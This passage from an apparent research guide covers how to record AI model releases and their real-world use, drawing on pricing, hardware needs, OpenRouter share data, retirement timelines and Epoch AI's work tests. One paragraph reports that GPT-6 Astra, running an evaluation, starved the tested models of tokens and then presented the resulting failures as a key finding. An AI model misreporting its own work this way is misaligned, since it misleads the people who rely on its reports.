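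A large developer produces so many test versions that requiring it to report them all would make the important ones hard to find. A threshold based on capability or wide internal use would be better, though developers could partly control which models meet it by choosing when and how to test.

With those limits, the case for confidential reporting is stronger than the case against it, because a short report takes little work and may give governments months of warning. The reports would add little to a public chronology unless governments later published the dates. They could do so once each model had been released or retired, when revealing its earlier secret existence would give away much less.

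## Comparing availability with actual use

A release date is the first day anyone outside the developer could have used a model. Most users start later, and many people never start, because they can't afford the model, lack the hardware or skills, or face some other barrier.

Price matters even to large companies. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2 is too expensive for many tasks. Developers usually charge by the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. Scenarica's newsletter article *Three Words* gives list prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written for Claude Opus 4.8, and $1.40 and $4.40 for GLM-5.2. A job that reads two million tokens and writes 200,000 would cost $15.00 with Opus and $3.68 with GLM-5.2. For a company that runs the job a thousand times a day, the difference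 would be $11,320 a day.

People also need to know how to use a model. *AI is automating work, but leadership remains a human task* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which 97% of human resources leaders said their organisations offered AI training, but only 39% of employees said they had received any. Some of the others may have gone without training because they ignored the offer.

Companies that build software on a model have to test each new version before they switch, and sometimes they have to switch because the old model is being shut down. According to *When the Model Retires* (2026), OpenAI scheduled six models, including GPT-4 and o1, for shutdown on 23 October 2026. Some of the rise in a newer model's use around such a date therefore comes from companies that had to switch.

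Other barriers have already come up in individual cases. GovAI found that missing language support had held back some European releases. The June order cut off Fable 5's users, and Hugging Face's investigators turned to GLM-5.2 after closed models refused to help them.

A user can start using a model only once every prerequisite is met. Commey notes that prerequisites met in parallel take as long as the slowest one, while the times for those met in sequence add up. If a hospital needs three months for legal approval, one to install hardware and two to train staff, it could start using a model three months after release if it does all three at once, or six months after if it does them one at a time.

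### Hardware for Kimi K3

Anyone has been able to download Kimi K3 since 27 July 2026, but very few people own a machine that can run it. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026). Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerator chips. The cloud company Hyperstack says this is because K3 runs more efficiently when many chips can exchange data at high speed.

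According to Northflank, another cloud company, smaller setups also work, and Moonshot hasn't published a minimum. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, recommends eight Nvidia B300 or AMD MI355X chips as the easiest option. AMD also tested K3 on eight of its own chips. Older chips have less memory, so a user needs more of them. The deployment report *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes a setup with 16 Nvidia H200s. Eight H200s, with 141 gigabytes each, would hold 1,128 gigabytes, too little for K3's 1,560 gigabytes of weights.

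Even eight of these chips cost far more than most people can afford, but people without them can still benefit from the download because other companies can run the model and sell access to it. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* compared prices for 43 open-weight models sold by both their developers and outside companies. The developer charged more than the cheapest outside host in 86% of the daily comparisons. For Moonshot's models, the cheapest outside host typically charged about 19% less than Moonshot. A use record should therefore separate people who run K3 themselves from people who buy access to someone else's copy.

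### How quickly buyers move on

That study, which Yukun Zhang, Tianyang Zhang and Qiqi Xu published in December 2026, is also good evidence of how long buyers keep using a model. Its data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells API access to models from almost every major developer and publishes how many tokens each model processes. The researchers rebuilt the weekly totals from 437 Internet Archive captures made between November 2023 and October 2026, and used OpenRouter's data service for the last 22 weeks. They then multiplied tokens by list prices to estimate each version's revenue.

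Next, they matched OpenRouter's model names to the versions that Artificial Analysis had tested. They compared the names after removing dates and tags, then checked every match among the 300 largest models by hand. The matched versions accounted for 73% of tokens in the first half of 2024 and at least 81% in each later half-year.

They dated each version from its listed release or its first week of traffic on OpenRouter, whichever came first. Traffic data is a useful check on a chronology because people sometimes use a model before its developer announces it. Scenarica reports that LongCat-2.0, from the Chinese company Meituan, was near the top of OpenRouter's rankings for two months before anyone in the West noticed. If traffic begins before a model's recorded release date, the compiler should look for an earlier release.

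The study called a version "frontier" if its capability when it arrived was in the top tenth of all versions then available. It measured each version's share of revenue starting in the fourth week, to give buyers time to try it. The median frontier version had lost half its share twelve weeks later and 96% after a year.

How quickly a frontier version's share of tokens fell varied with the type of work. In programming, which made up half of the classified traffic, the share halved in about nine weeks. In role-play this took 29 weeks, and in translation the share didn't fall at all. In 2026, versions more than a year old handled 12% of translation tokens but only 0.2% of programming tokens.

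Developers keep serving old versions long after most buyers on OpenRouter have left. Across 141 dated versions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, the median service life was 16 months. Developers typically gave final notice of retirement after 11 months, when a version had 2.5% of its peak share. Siddiqui's separate count of 22 retirements, recalculated in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026), also has a median of about 16 months, although individual cases range from four to 40. An access record would show a typical version as equally available in its second and fifteenth months, even though hardly anyone on OpenRouter was still choosing it by the fifteenth.

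### Losing share without losing revenue

A version can lose most of its share of a growing market and still bring in almost as much revenue as before. OpenRouter's paid market grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year, so a version that kept a twelfth of its original share would bring in the same revenue. Among the 28 frontier versions still on sale after a year, the median version had lost 91% of its share but only 8% of its revenue.

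That figure is probably too favourable for the market as a whole. It leaves out versions that developers withdrew within the year, and OpenRouter grew faster than the largest developers. Measured against those developers' revenue growth, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

To find out where the lost share went, Zhang, Zhang and Xu assumed that versions at least 26 weeks old stayed equally appealing if their prices hadn't changed. If those versions lost share as a group, the alternatives must have become more attractive, and the weekly data showed which ones had gained share. Newer versions from rival developers accounted for 84% of the loss. The developer's own newer versions accounted for a tenth to a third, depending on how readily buyers stay with the same developer.

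The share attributed to rivals falls to 68% if a frontier version only has to be in the top tenth of that week's new releases. In a week of weak releases, this looser rule can include a version that was already well behind the best models on sale. The share also falls, to 53%, if only versions at least a year old are assumed to have constant appeal. Rivals are still the largest cause in both cases, but "four fifths" is a rough estimate that depends on these assumptions.

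OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, by editing one piece of text in their software. Its data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts, people who use ChatGPT and other consumer apps, and anyone who runs Kimi K3 on their own chips. The researchers expect large companies to switch more slowly because they have to test each replacement. Consumer apps may drop old versions at least as quickly as OpenRouter's customers do, because developers usually change the default model on release day.

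*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* adds data from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which probably has more large corporate customers than OpenRouter. It found frequent turnover among the leading models there too, so the pattern may not be unique to OpenRouter.

Scientists are another group with different habits. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counted 8,931 mentions of models in biomedical papers, 28% of them of GPT-4. In 2.9% of cases, the model had already been retired when the paper came out. These mentions identify users whom a marketplace would miss, but they can't show when the models were used, because papers take months to publish.

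### Counting users

User counts cover many of the people missing from OpenRouter. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*. That is good evidence that AI products reach a huge number of people, but it doesn't show which capabilities they use. Someone who asks for one recipe counts the same as someone who spends the week writing software with OpenAI's best model. The total would be the same whether 1% of users (12 million) or 20% (240 million) chose that model.

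A count of new accounts can also overstate use, because many people try a model and leave. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* tracked new OpenRouter accounts that used models from five leading developers. Between 41% and 58% used the same developer's models again within twelve weeks, but only 6% to 13% were still active in the twelfth week.

Token counts measure the amount of processing, which can grow even if nobody makes more requests. The average request to a coding agent, a program that writes and tests software with little supervision, used 41,000 tokens in March 2026 and 118,000 in October. Because of that increase alone, an analyst who treated tokens as a count of tasks would conclude that use had almost tripled.

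### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Neither a high score nor heavy use shows that a model can do a whole job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports how six models performed on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest ECI scores.

An earlier round of the test shows how demanding that standard is. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a model had to meet every requirement Epoch AI would apply to a person's work. In that round, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

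A model that scores 65% may have met the easier requirements and failed the important ones, so the score doesn't mean it can take over 65% of the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Its report then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Anyone who relied on the report would have drawn the wrong conclusion, even if the rest of it was good.

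The index ranking didn't hold on these tasks either. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the ECI (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*), but the two tied on Epoch AI's work.

Epoch AI's test leaves out some work that AI can already do. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks once models can do them, models could keep failing the test even as they take over more of the work.

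Models do better on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI completes a paid freelance project at least as well as a professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result rose from 2.5% at the index's launch to 15.8% with Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, warn that tasks like these are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean AI could do a whole job. Epoch AI's tasks require a model to gather context for itself, which probably explains part of the difference in scores.

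### Adding a use column

The use column works best as a link to a separate table, because one model version can have several measures of use, each covering a different group. Here are two entries for Heron 3, the invented model from earlier, with invented figures:

| Field | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Week beginning | 6 April 2026 | 5 October 2026 |
| Group measured | Buyers on one API marketplace | Buyers on one API marketplace |
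| Amount of use | 300 billion tokens | 320 billion tokens |
| Marketplace total | 20 trillion tokens | 160 trillion tokens |
| Share | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Groups not covered | App subscribers, Alder's direct API customers | The same, plus people running the weights themselves |

Heron 3's share fell by 87% while its use rose by 7%, so a chart of either figure alone would be misleading. The last field changes because Alder published the weights in September. Some buyers may have started running the model on their own machines, which would appear as lost use in the marketplace's data.

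To fill in the table, a compiler can follow these steps:

1. Choose the measure to suit the question: users for how many people a model reaches, tokens for the amount of processing, and revenue for what buyers will pay.
2. Copy both the amount and the total it belongs to, and save the source page, since live rankings change every week.
3. Match each name to a model version, check the largest matches by hand, and publish the share of use left unmatched. If the source names only a product, such as ChatGPT, leave the version blank.
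4. Record the first documented use by each important group, with the barriers it faced and the date each one fell.
5. Mark every group as "measured", "partly measured" or "not measured", and enter zero only if someone looked and found no use.

Most groups will be marked "not measured" for most models. On a heatmap, those cells should have the same diagonal lines as any other unchecked cell.
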